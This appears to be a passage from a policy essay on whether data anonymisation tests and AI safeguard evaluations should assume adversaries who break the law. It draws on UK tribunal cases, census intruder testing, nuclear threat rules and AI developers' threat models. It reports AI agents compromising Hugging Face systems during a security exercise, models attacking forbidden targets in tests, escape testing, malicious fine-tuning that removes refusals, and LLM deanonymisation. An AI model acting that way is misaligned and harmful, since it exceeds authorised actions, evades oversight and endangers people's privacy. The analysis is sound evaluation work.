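Much of the British case law on the test comes from freedom-of-information disputes. Public authorities must release information on request unless an exemption applies, and one exemption covers other people's personal data. Tribunals therefore have to decide whether statistics about patients or tenants are anonymous. The First-tier Tribunal hears appeals against the ICO's decisions, and the Upper Tribunal hears further appeals on points of law.

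In *The Information Commissioner v Miller* (2018), an Upper Tribunal case about old homelessness statistics, Judge Markus quoted the ICO's 2012 description of the intruder, including the sentence about burglary, as guidance on applying the test. Markus noted that an earlier Upper Tribunal decision was consistent with the test but had not expressly adopted it. The judgment also cited a 2010 Scottish ruling that looked beyond the ordinary person to a "determined person with a particular reason" to identify someone, such as an investigative journalist. The ICO's 2025 guidance uses almost the same phrase.

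Two barristers at Monckton Chambers, in a case digest that opens with *Cabinet Office v Information Commissioner and Ashton*, write that the Upper Tribunal "approved" the motivated intruder test in *Miller*. That slightly overstates the judgment's wording, and *Miller* is in any case weak support for excluding crime. The case concerned homelessness figures that were already several years old when Miller asked for them. According to the ICO's *FOI Policy Review* of the decision, the judge thought it "quite fantastical" that anybody would still be motivated enough to identify people from them. Since nobody was expected to try, it made no difference which laws an intruder might break.

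In *Morton*, another case from 2018, the Upper Tribunal did expect an intruder. Wirral council had refused to release a report about its treatment of whistleblowers. According to Monckton Chambers, the tribunal found that people who knew the council could identify individuals in the report even after redaction. It then considered separately whether anybody would try, and thought an investigative journalist was highly likely to. The journalist could succeed by reading press reports and interviewing staff, so the tribunal's finding again did not depend on the intruder committing a crime.

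The First-tier Tribunal was more explicit in a dispute over a clinical trial of treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome, run by Queen Mary University of London with 640 patients. Stevens & Bolton's *Disclosure of clinical trial data ordered* explains that the tribunal applied the test without assuming criminality, and rejected the view that an assessor must always plan for the worst case. The IPKat (2016), a legal blog, reports that a majority thought the risk of identification remote, and the university had to release the data. The case is the clearest example of the old assumption, which excluded crime and here made it easier for a member of the public to obtain research data. Counting every conceivable criminal would have given the university a reason to refuse almost any such request.

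### Spivack and the place of likelihood

The most precise ruling on likelihood is the Upper Tribunal's *NHS Business Services Authority v Information Commissioner and Spivack* (2021). Spivack regularly asked the authority which pharmacies had dispensed Stiripentol, an epilepsy drug prescribed to children, and it had always answered in full. In 2019 it withheld the name and location of every pharmacy that had supplied fewer than five items, which affected all but two of the entries in its records. It was concerned that someone, such as a journalist, a relative or a company marketing cannabis-based medicines, might combine those details with other information and identify a child.

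The authority argued that the law concerned the risk of identification, so that data was personal unless the risk was insignificant or sufficiently remote. Judge Jacobs disagreed. He held that data is personal only if somebody can actually identify a specific individual from it, using the means reasonably likely to be used. Once an assessor has decided which means those are, the law adds no further test of remoteness or likelihood. Identifying a pool of possible patients is not enough, because choosing among them requires a guess. The authority's own statistician had conceded that the matches were only likely, since a child might, for example, be getting the medicine through a hospital. That concession decided the case, and Spivack was entitled to the information.

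So an assessor considers likelihood when deciding which methods to count, but not when deciding what those methods achieve. This makes the decision whether to count crime more important. Suppose a thief could steal a pharmacy's records and use them to identify one of the children with certainty. If theft is a means reasonably likely to be used, the data is personal, even though the theft may never happen. Otherwise, the assessor ignores the theft entirely.

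The judgment also contains a passage that favours exclusion. Jacobs compared the CJEU's *Breyer* judgment with the adviser's opinion on which it relied, and with the French, German, Italian and Spanish versions. This suggested that the English text ties cost too closely to impossibility. Jacobs read the adviser as treating cost, impracticality and illegality as separate obstacles, any of which can prevent identification. But the case was about guesswork, and Jacobs did not consider how to treat an intruder who ignores the law.

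The 2025 guidance is hard to reconcile with this ruling in two ways. The ICO still tells organisations that data is anonymous once the likelihood of identification is "sufficiently remote", which is close to the threshold the authority unsuccessfully argued for. An organisation that withheld statistics because a criminal might misuse them would also be following the ICO's advice, but a requester could challenge this by citing *Breyer* and the judge's list. Jacobs declined to rely on ICO guidance because it does not bind the tribunal.

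### A test with law-abiding intruders

The British courts have also pushed organisations to test their assumptions. In 2011 the High Court held that detailed abortion statistics were not personal data, after the Department of Health failed to produce practical evidence that anyone could identify patients from them. With that case in mind, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) asked real people to play the intruder before it published tables from the 2011 census, as Tudor, Cornish and Spicer (2013) describe in *Intruder Testing on the 2011 UK Census*.

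The tables gave counts rather than individual records, but some counts were as low as one, for areas with as few as 40 households. To protect people, the ONS had swapped some households with similar ones elsewhere before producing the tables. It swapped households with unusual characteristics more often and kept the details of the method secret. A count of one might therefore describe a real resident or somebody swapped in from another area. The ONS wanted enough uncertainty that most claims to have found someone would be wrong, though it did not expect to make every identification impossible.

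Because the data was still secret, the testers needed security clearance. The ONS used 18 insiders, all staff except one contractor. Each had a session of about three and a half hours with 89 of the riskiest tables for an area they had chosen, often their own. They got a short briefing, a guide to finding people online, a second laptop with unrestricted internet access, and up to £50 for paid search sites. They could use public sources and their personal knowledge, but not private databases such as those a company might hold. This limit came from the statute on census confidentiality, which defines identification by what somebody can deduce from the statistics and other *published* information.

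Together they made more than 50 claims, and stated how confident they were in each. Staff then checked the claims against scanned census forms.

| Stated confidence | 0–19% | 20–39% | 40–59% | 60–79% | 80–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that proved right | 0% | 11% | 38% | 67% | 47% |

Testers who were almost certain were wrong slightly more often than right. Tudor and colleagues suspect that accuracy dipped in the highest confidence band because each band can contain only a few claims. Swapping caused some of the errors, but testers also misread tables, and several had forgotten what they wrote on their own census forms.

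Testers were correct in 36% of their claims about neighbours and 61% of their claims about themselves or their families. All but one of the claims concerned people the tester already knew something about. Only one tester made a claim by finding a person online and linking them to a table, and that claim was wrong. Testers rarely learned anything new about the people they did find.

This is good evidence that a competent person who obeys the law, works alone for an afternoon and uses public sources would struggle to find a stranger in these tables. The testers were probably better at this than most people, because they knew how the census worked. But the evidence is limited even for lawful intruders. If none of 18 people identifies a stranger, the true success rate could still be as high as about 15% per session, at the usual 95% confidence level, and anyone in the country could try, because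 the tables were public. Tudor and colleagues also note that the testers worked for the ONS, had little time and saw only some of the tables and areas.

The ONS counted the result as a success under the 2012 test, partly because the intruder in that test starts without prior knowledge. The figures for neighbours and families would matter more under the 2025 version, which takes into account the intruder's relationship to the person. An estranged husband knows his wife's age, job and health much as the testers knew their relatives'. Even so, he would have a substantial chance of being wrong, and he might learn nothing new from the table.

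The experiment offers almost no evidence about what criminals could do. An intruder with a stolen insurance database could have searched for thousands of people at once, which the testers could not do with public websites. Someone who bribed an ONS employee might have obtained the list of swapped households, which would show which counts were genuine, or the original forms, which would make the tables unnecessary. A longer test or more capable testers would not have revealed these weaknesses, because the specification ruled out the methods that exploit them.

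A lawful test is more informative when it succeeds than when it fails. Tudor and colleagues mention an earlier exercise in which students examined reoffending data that the Ministry of Justice planned to publish. The students matched an offender named on a local news site to a profile in the data, which was aggregated further before its final release. A criminal could make the same match. If lawful testers fail, however, the result applies only to people who accept the same limits.

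### How special skill becomes ordinary

The ICO excluded hackers and specialists in 2012 because few people had their abilities, but that reason weakens as tools improve. The barristers at Monckton Chambers noticed that nobody in *Miller* had considered modern data-matching techniques. They thought the legal test was flexible enough to include such techniques as they became more widespread. Generative AI has since spread these techniques quickly.

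Three papers used AI for tasks that an assessor might have classed as specialist work a few years earlier. Du and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, had AI agents collect pseudonymous users' public posts and infer personal details from them. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used a few plain-language requests to widely available models with web search to link some supposedly anonymous interviews with scientists to the scientists' published work. Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs*, found that agents could link pseudonymous online profiles to real people as well as a dedicated investigator could with hours of work per person.

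The ICO lists chatbots with libraries and church records, which treats them as something any intruder might use, regardless of the data's value. The census testers spent much of their limited time searching for individuals one by one, and an AI agent could now do much of that searching. Its matches would not necessarily be correct more often, because a convincing match between a person and a count of one could still point to a swapped household, and better searching would not reveal the swap. Protections that add uncertainty to the data hold up better against such agents than those that depend on the intruder being unskilled or impatient.

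When hacking skills are easy to acquire, assessors also have little reason besides the law to discount hackers, as is the case for controllers in the EU. The same issue can arise with prohibited methods, because a chatbot provider's terms may forbid using the chatbot to unmask people. An assessor who treated chatbots as an ordinary resource but assumed that everyone obeyed those terms would exclude the use that makes chatbots relevant.

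### The offence of re-identification

Since 2018, the intruder's goal can itself be a crime. Section 171 of the Data Protection Act 2018 makes it an offence to knowingly or recklessly re-identify de-identified personal data without the consent of the controller who de-identified it. Data is de-identified if nobody can attribute it to a specific person without additional information. It is also an offence to knowingly or recklessly process data that somebody has re-identified illegally. Courts can punish either offence with a fine but not with prison.

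An intruder can therefore commit a crime using only lawful sources. For example, someone might use the electoral roll and a local newspaper to match a patient record to a neighbour. Nothing unusual happens before the match, but the match itself may be an offence. If assessors excluded all crimes from the motivated intruder test, they would have to exclude most of the re-identification that the test is meant to assess. The existence of the offence is a poor reason to call the data anonymous, as the circularity argument about EU law showed.

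The Act provides defences, which the accused has to prove. They cover re-identification that is necessary to prevent or detect crime, required by law, or justified in the public interest. A person can also rely on a reasonable belief that they had consent from the individual or the controller, or that they were acting in the public interest with a view to publishing journalism, academic work, art or literature. A journalist or a privacy researcher, both of whom are on the ICO's list of possible intruders, might succeed with one of these defences, but a stalker or an industrial spy almost certainly would not. An assessor who assumed that nobody would commit this offence would therefore still consider the journalist and the researcher but exclude the stalker and the spy, who are more likely to do harm.

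Section 172 adds an exemption for people who test whether de-identification works. The tester must act for that purpose, without intending to cause or threaten damage or distress, and must reasonably believe that re-identifying the data is in the public interest. They must also notify the ICO or the responsible controller without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the re-identification. A company that hires testers can consent to their work, so the exemption matters most to outsiders who find a weakness without being invited to look for one.

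The exemption applies only to the offence of re-identification. A researcher who breaks into a pharmacy's computers to get matching records cannot use it to excuse the break-in, even if the purpose is to test the data. Testers can therefore lawfully do everything the 2012 intruder would do, including the final match. For the criminal methods added in 2025, they need another arrangement, such as having a controller give them the records a thief would have stolen.

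## Where does other law expect people to guard against crime?

Courts and regulators outside data protection also have to decide which crimes people should plan for. Their answers differ, largely because their rules have different purposes. Some rules allocate blame or cost after a loss, and these can excuse the victim of a crime because the criminal is more to blame. Others are meant to prevent harm by setting out in advance what a building, a machine or a company must withstand. These rules have less reason to excuse a failure to guard against crime, because a nuclear plant that gunmen can overrun is dangerous however guilty the gunmen are.

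### The photographed factory

In March 1969 an unknown client hired two photographers, Rolfe and Gary Christopher, to fly over a plant that DuPont was building in Beaumont, Texas. DuPont had developed a secret process for making methanol, and parts of it were visible from the air until the plant was finished. The Christophers took sixteen photographs, delivered them and refused to name the client. When DuPont sued, they argued that they had flown in public airspace, broken no aviation standard and owed DuPont no duty of confidence.

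In *E.I. duPont deNemours & Co. v. Christopher* (1970), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, ruled against photographers who had taken aerial pictures of a half-built DuPont plant. The court held that a competitor may discover a secret process through its own research or by taking the finished product apart, but may not take the process from an owner who is using reasonable precautions to keep it secret. Ordinary fences and roofs might count as reasonable precautions, but a roof over the unfinished plant would have been enormously expensive. Judge Goldberg wrote that "an impenetrable fortress is an unreasonable requirement", and he feared that companies would invent less if they had to pay for protection against every kind of spying.

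The court was deciding whether DuPont had a valid claim against the photographers, not whether its secret was safe. The secret was plainly unsafe, since anyone who had a camera and could pay for a short flight could have photographed the process.

The case also gives weaker support for ignoring illegal methods than it first appears to. The judges declined to decide whether the flight had broken aviation rules, because they considered the photography improper either way. They excused DuPont because the roof would have been expensive and it would have been unfair to make the company pay for one, and that reasoning applies equally to lawful and unlawful flights.

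### The unlocked door

Negligence law also decides who pays for a loss, but it can make a careless person pay for harm done by a criminal. According to *Negligence Liability for Crimes and Intentional Torts Committed by Others*, law students usually start out wanting to hold a mugger responsible rather than the careless person. Similarly, CALI's *Duty As a Function of Foreseeability* explains that landlords under the older common law were not liable when third parties committed crimes against their tenants.

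The Michigan Supreme Court's *Johnston v. Harris* (1972) concerned such a landlord. One evening in 1965, an elderly tenant came home to a small apartment building in inner-city Detroit. The outer door was always unlocked and the vestibule dimly lit. A youth waiting inside jerked the door open, hit the tenant and robbed him. Two lower courts held that the landlord's carelessness had not legally caused the injury. Chief Justice Kavanagh thought the court of appeals had read the tenant's argument too narrowly. The tenant was arguing that a dark, unlocked entrance in a high-crime area attracts criminals, so the landlord had made an assault more likely.

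Kavanagh relied on three sections of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American common law that judges may choose to follow:

- Under section 302B, conduct can be negligent because of the risk that somebody else will commit a crime.
- Under section 448, a crime normally relieves the careless person of responsibility. It does not if they realised, or should have realised, that they might be creating an opportunity for someone to commit it.
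- Section 449 covers what its heading in the American Law Institute's *Restatement (2d.) § 449* describes as criminal acts "the Probability of Which Makes Actor's Conduct Negligent". If the likelihood of the crime is what made the conduct careless, the crime is no defence.

Section 449 follows from the purpose of precautions. A landlord fits a lock to keep out intruders. If an intruder's crime excused him for not fitting one, his duty would apply only when nobody needed the lock. Similarly, an AI provider checks users' identities because some may lie about who they are.

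Kavanagh also cited cases with very different facts. In one, a bartender threw out a customer, knowing that two men who had been bothering him were waiting outside. They beat him, and the bar's owner had to pay damages. In another, an insurer sold an aunt a life insurance policy on a child, though she had no legally recognised interest in the child's life. The aunt murdered the child, and the court held that a jury could decide whether the insurer should have foreseen the murder.

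Foreseeability limits this liability. The Washington Supreme Court (2015) held that when a business's duty to protect its customers rests on earlier crimes, those crimes must have been recent enough and similar enough in nature and location. This rule is fair to a shopkeeper who could not have expected a robbery, but it works poorly for new kinds of systems, as does the EDPB's similar reliance on past breaches.

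### Gunmen, insiders and enemy states

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has written an adversary specification into law. Section 73.1 of the NRC's regulations, *Purpose and scope*, describes the "design basis threats" that operators use to design their protection against sabotage and the theft of nuclear material. The attackers are well trained, possibly by an army, and "willing to kill or be killed". They know which equipment to attack. They carry explosives and automatic weapons with silencers, and may split into groups that enter at different points. An insider may give them information, disable alarms or join the fighting. Operators also have to consider cyberattacks and, with exceptions for some licensees, bombs in vehicles and boats.

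Almost everything on this list is a serious crime, so an operator who excluded unlawful methods would have nothing left to defend against, except perhaps an insider's careless talk. The NRC requires "high assurance" of protection against these attackers. It has described them in its regulations since 1979 and revises the description as threats change.

The NRC limits the attackers by their capabilities, not by whether their methods are legal. It assumes they have hand-held weapons, hand-carried equipment, and land or water vehicles. It leaves out aircraft, but illegality doesn't explain the omission, because shooting a guard is just as illegal as hijacking a plane.

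US nuclear licensing rules are meant to prevent harm, but they leave out some attackers. Under the NRC's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (1967), applicants for a reactor licence do not have to include design features or other measures specifically to protect against attacks by an enemy of the United States, "whether a foreign government or other person". The exclusion is still current policy, and the NRC's *Attacks and destructive acts* repeats it in a newer set of licensing rules.

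The rule excludes hostile states because of who they are, however, not because their methods are illegal. Operators have to plan for an explosive carried by a criminal gang, but not specifically for the same explosive carried by a hostile state's soldiers. The rule doesn't say why, but the reason is probably that defending the country is the armed forces' job. If so, the exclusion divides the cost of defence between a company and its government, and is not evidence that the reactor would survive an attack. An evaluator could reasonably leave hostile states to somebody else too, but would have to say who is responsible for defending against them and check that they are doing it.

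The boundary is also unclear in practice, because a hostile state could send a small team with rifles and explosives, and defences built for the design basis threat would be used against them too.

### Machines and foreseeable misuse

Product-safety law covers a wider range of rule-breakers, from hackers to workers in a hurry. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) sets safety requirements for machinery, which manufacturers must meet by 20 January 2027, according to Controls, Drives & Automation's *Stay safe and get compliant*. Where appropriate to the circumstances and the risks, control systems will have to withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that lead to a hazardous situation. Manufacturers must protect safety-critical software against both accidental and intentional corruption. The machine must also record evidence of any intervention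 in that software, whether legitimate or not.

Suppose a factory press is connected to a network, and an intruder could restart it while a worker's hand is inside. That would be a crime, but the regulation has no exception for crimes. The manufacturer has to consider whether such an attempt is reasonably foreseeable. It also has to consider how severe the injury would be, because the regulation defines risk as a combination of probability and severity.

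The regulation separately addresses "reasonably foreseeable misuse" by users, which means using a machine in a way that its instructions do not intend but that may result from "readily predictable human behaviour". For example, a worker might defeat a guard to finish a job sooner, and the regulation requires guards that are not easy to bypass. Under the regulation, the manufacturer first tries to remove the hazard through design, then adds protective measures, and only then warns users about the remaining risks. A manufacturer therefore can't rely only on an instruction not to remove the guard.

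The EU's AI Act (2024) uses the same phrase for AI systems, to mean use that does not fit the system's intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. The Act's duties for high-risk systems include evaluating the risks of such misuse and, separately, making the system resilient against unauthorised third parties who exploit its vulnerabilities. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers more powerful models.

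Under both definitions, a provider's prohibition of a method is a reason to include that method in the evaluation. By forbidding a foreseeable use, the provider helps to establish that the use is misuse, which it must then assess.

The phrase "reasonably foreseeable" is still open to argument. A provider could contend that a complicated fraud using fifty stolen accounts is too unusual to foresee, and neither definition sets a numerical threshold. But the provider would have to argue that people are unlikely to commit such a fraud, not just that it is illegal.

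### Blame and prevention

The distinction between allocating blame and preventing harm fits these cases fairly well but needs adjusting. Negligence law allocates blame, yet it can hold the landlord liable. In *du Pont*, the company lost its own secret, whereas the landlord's carelessness led to someone else's injury. It is easier to excuse people for failing to protect themselves than for exposing others to a criminal.

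Rules meant to prevent harm also have limits, such as the NRC's exclusion of enemy states. These limits usually depend on the attacker's identity or power, or on how foreseeable the attack is. Data-protection law is the exception. It is meant to protect people, but the CJEU's remark in *Breyer* seems to let a legal prohibition alone justify discounting a method.

An AI developer can face both kinds of rule over a single crime. Suppose an outsider bribes an employee to copy a model's weights. If the developer sues the outsider for stealing a trade secret, it can cite DuPont to argue that it took reasonable precautions. But the outsider can now run the model without the developer's safeguards, and those precautions won't protect anyone he harms with it. So the developer could deserve to win its lawsuit and still have failed a safeguard evaluation.

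Legal standards of reasonable care can help a developer decide how much to spend on security, but they can't show whether the security works. An evaluator who finds that bribery would succeed should report it, even if preventing the bribery would cost more than any court would demand, because someone else may have to decide whether to release the model.

### The New York Times's prompts

The New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, filed in federal court in Manhattan in December 2023, includes a dispute over prohibited methods. The Times accuses the companies of copying its articles, and its evidence included Exhibit J, a collection of outputs in which ChatGPT's underlying model reproduced them. When OpenAI moved to dismiss parts of the case in February 2024, it alleged that the Times had paid someone to exploit a bug with "deceptive prompts that blatantly violate OpenAI's terms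 of use", according to IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025). The Times called the accusation "as irrelevant as it is false". OpenAI still calls the prompting a clear misuse of its products in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*.

The accusation has not kept the outputs out of the case. In April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein let the Times pursue a claim of contributory infringement, which would hold OpenAI responsible for copying by its users. Bloomberg Law's *Examples Boosted News Outlets’ OpenAI Claims, Judge Says* (2025) reports that he relied on hundreds of pages of examples from the Times and on "widely publicized" infringement by users. But a judge takes a complaint's factual allegations as true at that stage, so the ruling did not settle how easily ordinary users could get such outputs. OpenAI kept pressing the point. In March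 2026 it asked for the prompts behind Exhibit J and for permission to question the consultant who had worked on it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT’s Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026).

The contributory claim then ended for a different reason. In *Cox v. Sony* (2026), the US Supreme Court held that contributory liability requires intent. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How courts are starting to apply Cox* explains that a copyright owner can show intent only by proving that the provider actively induced the infringement or that its service had no substantial lawful use. The Times dropped the claim in June, as ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI* (2026) reports. *Cox* is another rule that allocates blame. It excuses a company for its customers' infringement even though the company is not the victim, but it gives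 no reason to think that the customers will stop.

The remaining dispute is mainly about whether OpenAI's own copying was fair use. Here the two sides have swapped positions on written prohibitions. The publishers argue that they objected to the copying through their terms of use, among other ways, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). OpenAI replies that publishers gave its browsing tool implied permission until they blocked it, for instance with robots.txt, a file that lists the pages automated visitors should not access.

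Stein has already considered robots.txt in a related claim by the publisher Ziff Davis. He held that the file does not control access to a website in the sense that US copyright law requires, as ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein rejects Ziff Davis DMCA claim* (2025) describes. The statute covers measures that a visitor needs the owner's authority to get past, and a visitor can ignore robots.txt. Similarly, a provider's terms of use don't stop anyone from typing a prohibited prompt, though breaking them may have consequences.

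OpenAI has meanwhile developed a better argument, based on how often people get copied text. *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's expert searched 20 million real ChatGPT conversations for the publishers' articles and found 24 verbatim matches, or 0.00012%. He also used more than 9,400 "adversarial" prompts to try to force the models to reproduce 19 articles, and recovered 2.3% of their content on average. OpenAI says "no ordinary user would conceive of" these adversarial methods. Experts for three of the publishers used over 250 million prompts, along with models and settings that ordinary ChatGPT users do not have. By OpenAI's account, they got partial copies of fewer than 2.6% of the articles.

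These figures come from one side's brief, but they are more informative than the complaint about terms of use. The conversations came from real users, including any who ignored the terms, so they help show what people do, not just what they agreed to. They don't show everything the models have retained, because OpenAI trains its models to refuse such requests. OpenAI's expert also had to use adversarial prompts himself to find out what they could extract.

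Hendrix (2026) reports in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that Stein had not ruled on fair use by mid-November 2026, shortly after he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders. If he accepts the argument about frequency, it will be hard to apply to safety evaluations. At OpenAI's rate, a billion conversations would contain about 1,200 verbatim matches. These short extracts from old articles would probably cost a newspaper very little. But if each match were a working set of instructions for a nerve agent, the same rate would be intolerable, and the person asking for them would not be an ordinary user.

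## Which adversaries do AI developers and evaluators assume?

AI developers, and the public bodies that advise them, mostly describe an adversary by what the person knows, how much they can spend and how long they will keep trying. Few list respect for the law as a separate attribute, so readers have to infer whether an evaluation counts unlawful methods from the methods it mentions and what it leaves out of scope.

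### Skill, resources and patience

In *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, the AI Security Institute asks developers to begin a safeguard evaluation by writing down what their safeguards must prevent. It recommends, as an optional addition, that they state which threat actors they have in mind and what they are assuming. In the remaining four steps, developers list their safeguards, gather evidence about them, plan regular reassessments and decide whether all this is enough. The paper comes with a template of questions for developers to answer.

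NIST expects developers to list adversaries before training starts. One capability may need several threat profiles, since a criminal organisation and a state would use automated searches for software flaws in different ways. Developers should also estimate how many malicious actors exist and consider their "motivations, willingness, and capacity to enact harm". A person's willingness to cause harm doesn't determine which methods they would use. For example, an extremist planning a murder may avoid using stolen accounts for fear of attracting the police.

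The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to meet their duties under the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code covers the most advanced models and commits companies that sign it to "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" in the scenarios they assess. Elicitation means getting the best performance out of a model, for instance by writing better prompts, connecting it to other software, giving it more computing time or training it further. If a fraud ring could hire a programmer to build tools around the model, the evaluator needs tools at least as good.

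This duty depends on what misusers can get out of the model, regardless of how they pay for computing. A group that runs the model on stolen computing credit gets as many answers as one that pays, so an evaluator who ignored the stolen credit would not match that group. Matching is also only a minimum. The code separately calls for techniques that reduce the risk of underestimating a model, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the same aim as a common feature of developers' published policies.

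Developers describe adversaries largely by their skill. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with that model, has two levels for biological and chemical weapons. The "High" level concerns a novice who pursues a known pathogen, and the "Critical" level an expert who pursues a new one. OpenAI then considers how the obstacles differ for lone individuals, non-state groups, state programmes, insiders and autonomous AI agents. In 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* tied stronger protections to models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use weapons of mass destruction. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* referred that year to actors with limited resources.

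None of these levels specifies whether the person breaks the law. The EU code defines an outside attacker only by the number of people, their experience, the months and money they spend, and the infrastructure and access they start with. It uses the word "lawlessness" for a tendency of AI models to act without reasonable regard for the legal duties that would bind a person in the same position, which signatories treat as a possible source of risk.

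### Rule-breaking among the listed methods

OpenAI comes closest to saying outright that its adversary breaks rules. GPT-6 Astra was the first model it rated Critical for cybersecurity, meaning the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step guidance. The threat model for this risk includes "compromised trusted identities", repeated attempts, and users who split a harmful project across several sessions, accounts and products so that each step looks acceptable. Taking over somebody's account is usually a crime, but splitting up a project may break only the terms of use. OpenAI gives no sign of discounting either method.

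Stolen accounts matter because some accounts allow more than others. OpenAI's Daybreak Blue programme gives selected organisations more help with defensive security work. With that access, Astra completed every task in OpenAI's test of finding, analysing and patching vulnerabilities. Much of this work is equally useful to an attacker, who would gain more from stealing a Daybreak Blue account than from opening a new one.

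OpenAI is less explicit about biology. It expects misusers to probe the model persistently, and it worries less about a single bad answer because it thinks they would need repeated, tailored help over many steps. It therefore relies on refusals, blocks and bans to slow them down. As the example of the fraudster showed, bans slow people down only if new accounts are expensive. OpenAI has analysed three scenarios in depth, each with a different pathogen and threat actor, but keeps them confidential because the details could help an attacker. It has shown them to selected third parties, who can check what the actors in the scenarios do after a ban.

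Several of these documents cover employees who betray their employer. NIST tells developers to consider staff who act maliciously or work with an outside attacker. The European Commission includes disgruntled employees and industrial spies among "insider threats", and the code's countermeasures include background checks and periodic tests of employees' integrity. These precautions make sense only if an adversary might break the law or their contract.

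Developers also have to consider the model itself as an adversary. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes two routes to serious cyber harm: a malicious user, and a model taking actions that nobody authorised. The second had already happened in July, when AI agents working on a security exercise compromised systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI later built a test in which a model could attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving its task. With its usual safeguards off, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the forbidden targets in 56% of tests that simulated the original exercise, while Astra never did.

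OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) continues this approach. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI has teams of its models try to escape their isolated training environments. Nobody running such a test would assume that a model will stay inside because the rules forbid it to leave. Evaluators should need just as much evidence before assuming that an unknown paying user will follow the rules.

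### Two scales from computer security

Security specialists have graded attackers for much longer than AI developers have, and two of their scales are relevant here. Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the research organisation RAND published the first in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which sorts people who might try to steal a model's weights into five categories.

| Category | Comparable to | Time | Budget up to |
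|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | One person with general security skills | Days | $1,000 |
| Opportunistic professional | One such person with attack tools already in place | Weeks | $10,000 |
| Crime syndicate or insider | Ten experienced professionals | Months | $1 million |
| Leading state agency, ordinary operation | 100 specialists | A year | $10 million |
| Top state agency, highest-priority operation | 1,000 specialists | Years | $1 billion |

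RAND's list of ways to steal model weights includes bribery, extortion and physical break-ins. RAND limits the assumed attacker only by capability, as the US rules for nuclear plants do.

The European Commission defines "non-state external threats" in almost the same words as RAND's third category, but with the budget in euros. Signatories have to set a security goal that covers such attackers, insiders and any other threat actors they expect. Each company can therefore decide whether it expects attacks from a foreign intelligence service.

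Under the definition, the attackers have major infrastructure for cyberattacks but "no pre-existing access to the target organisation". This last condition is easy to misread, because it describes only where the attackers start. The definition allows them to use their €1 million to try to buy an employee's password in the first week. An evaluator who took the condition to mean that outsiders never have inside access would exclude bribery and stolen credentials without mentioning the law.

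The other scale comes from the Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying the security of products such as smart cards. Evaluators rate the "attack potential" that an attack requires by adding up points for time, expertise, knowledge of the product, opportunity to access it, and equipment. Under the 2017 edition of the standard's evaluation method, an attack scores 22 points if it takes an expert (6) up to a month (4) with easy access to the product (1) and ordinary equipment (0), and requires a design document that only a handful of employees may see (11). That score falls in the "high" band, so a product that claims to resist only weaker attackers can still pass even if this attack works against it.

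If somebody then posts the document online, knowledge drops to 0 points and the total drops to 11, two bands lower. The lower score reflects how much easier the attack has become, whether or not the leak was a crime.

Under the Common Criteria, evaluators therefore rate unlawful methods by how difficult they are. Bribing an employee for the document counts as difficult because few employees have it and the company watches them. Evaluators add no points for the attacker's fear of prison. An evaluator who applied this scale strictly would include unlawful methods in full, and one who wanted to discount them for being unlawful would need a sixth heading. The scale also has a practical advantage for AI evaluators, who could use the "opportunity" heading to record how many accounts and attempts an attack needs.

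### An adversary who can retrain the model

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, users can train away its refusals as well as ignore the terms of use. Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at the company retrained the model as a malicious user might, a procedure they call malicious fine-tuning (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).

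They assumed an adversary with strong technical skills and plenty of computing power, and tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they assembled tasks related to creating biological threats, let the model browse the web and rewarded it for doing well. For cybersecurity, they trained it as a coding agent on exercises that involve breaking into deliberately vulnerable systems. They then compared the results with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with open-weight models from other companies, including DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.

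The retrained model did worse than o3, which OpenAI had rated below its High threshold in both fields. At most, it added slightly to the biological capabilities already available from other open-weight models. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

The study is a good example of including a method in full. Retraining an open-weight model is usually lawful, so here only the adversary's goal is criminal. OpenAI's usual defences against misuse, such as bans, could not stop this adversary, and the researchers did not assume they would. The result covers only the training methods of 2025, but the weights will stay available as those methods improve. A real adversary might also train on material that a company can't lawfully use, such as stolen laboratory records, and the company may not be able to make up for lacking that material by using more computing power.

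The EU code applies similar thinking to advanced models in general. It names fine-tuning as a way to measure what a model can do, and calls for safeguards that can withstand "fine-tuning attacks". When a model stays on the developer's servers, evaluators can often take the simpler approach of testing a copy without the safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests on such a copy of a successor to GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI never released that copy to the public. Such a test covers anyone who gets past all the safeguards, by any method. It may still underestimate someone who steals the weights, since a thief can add skills through training as well as remove refusals.

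These approaches compare as follows. Lawfulness is not a separate attribute in any of them.

| | How the adversary is described | Rule-breaking methods mentioned | Left out or left open |
|---|---|---|---|
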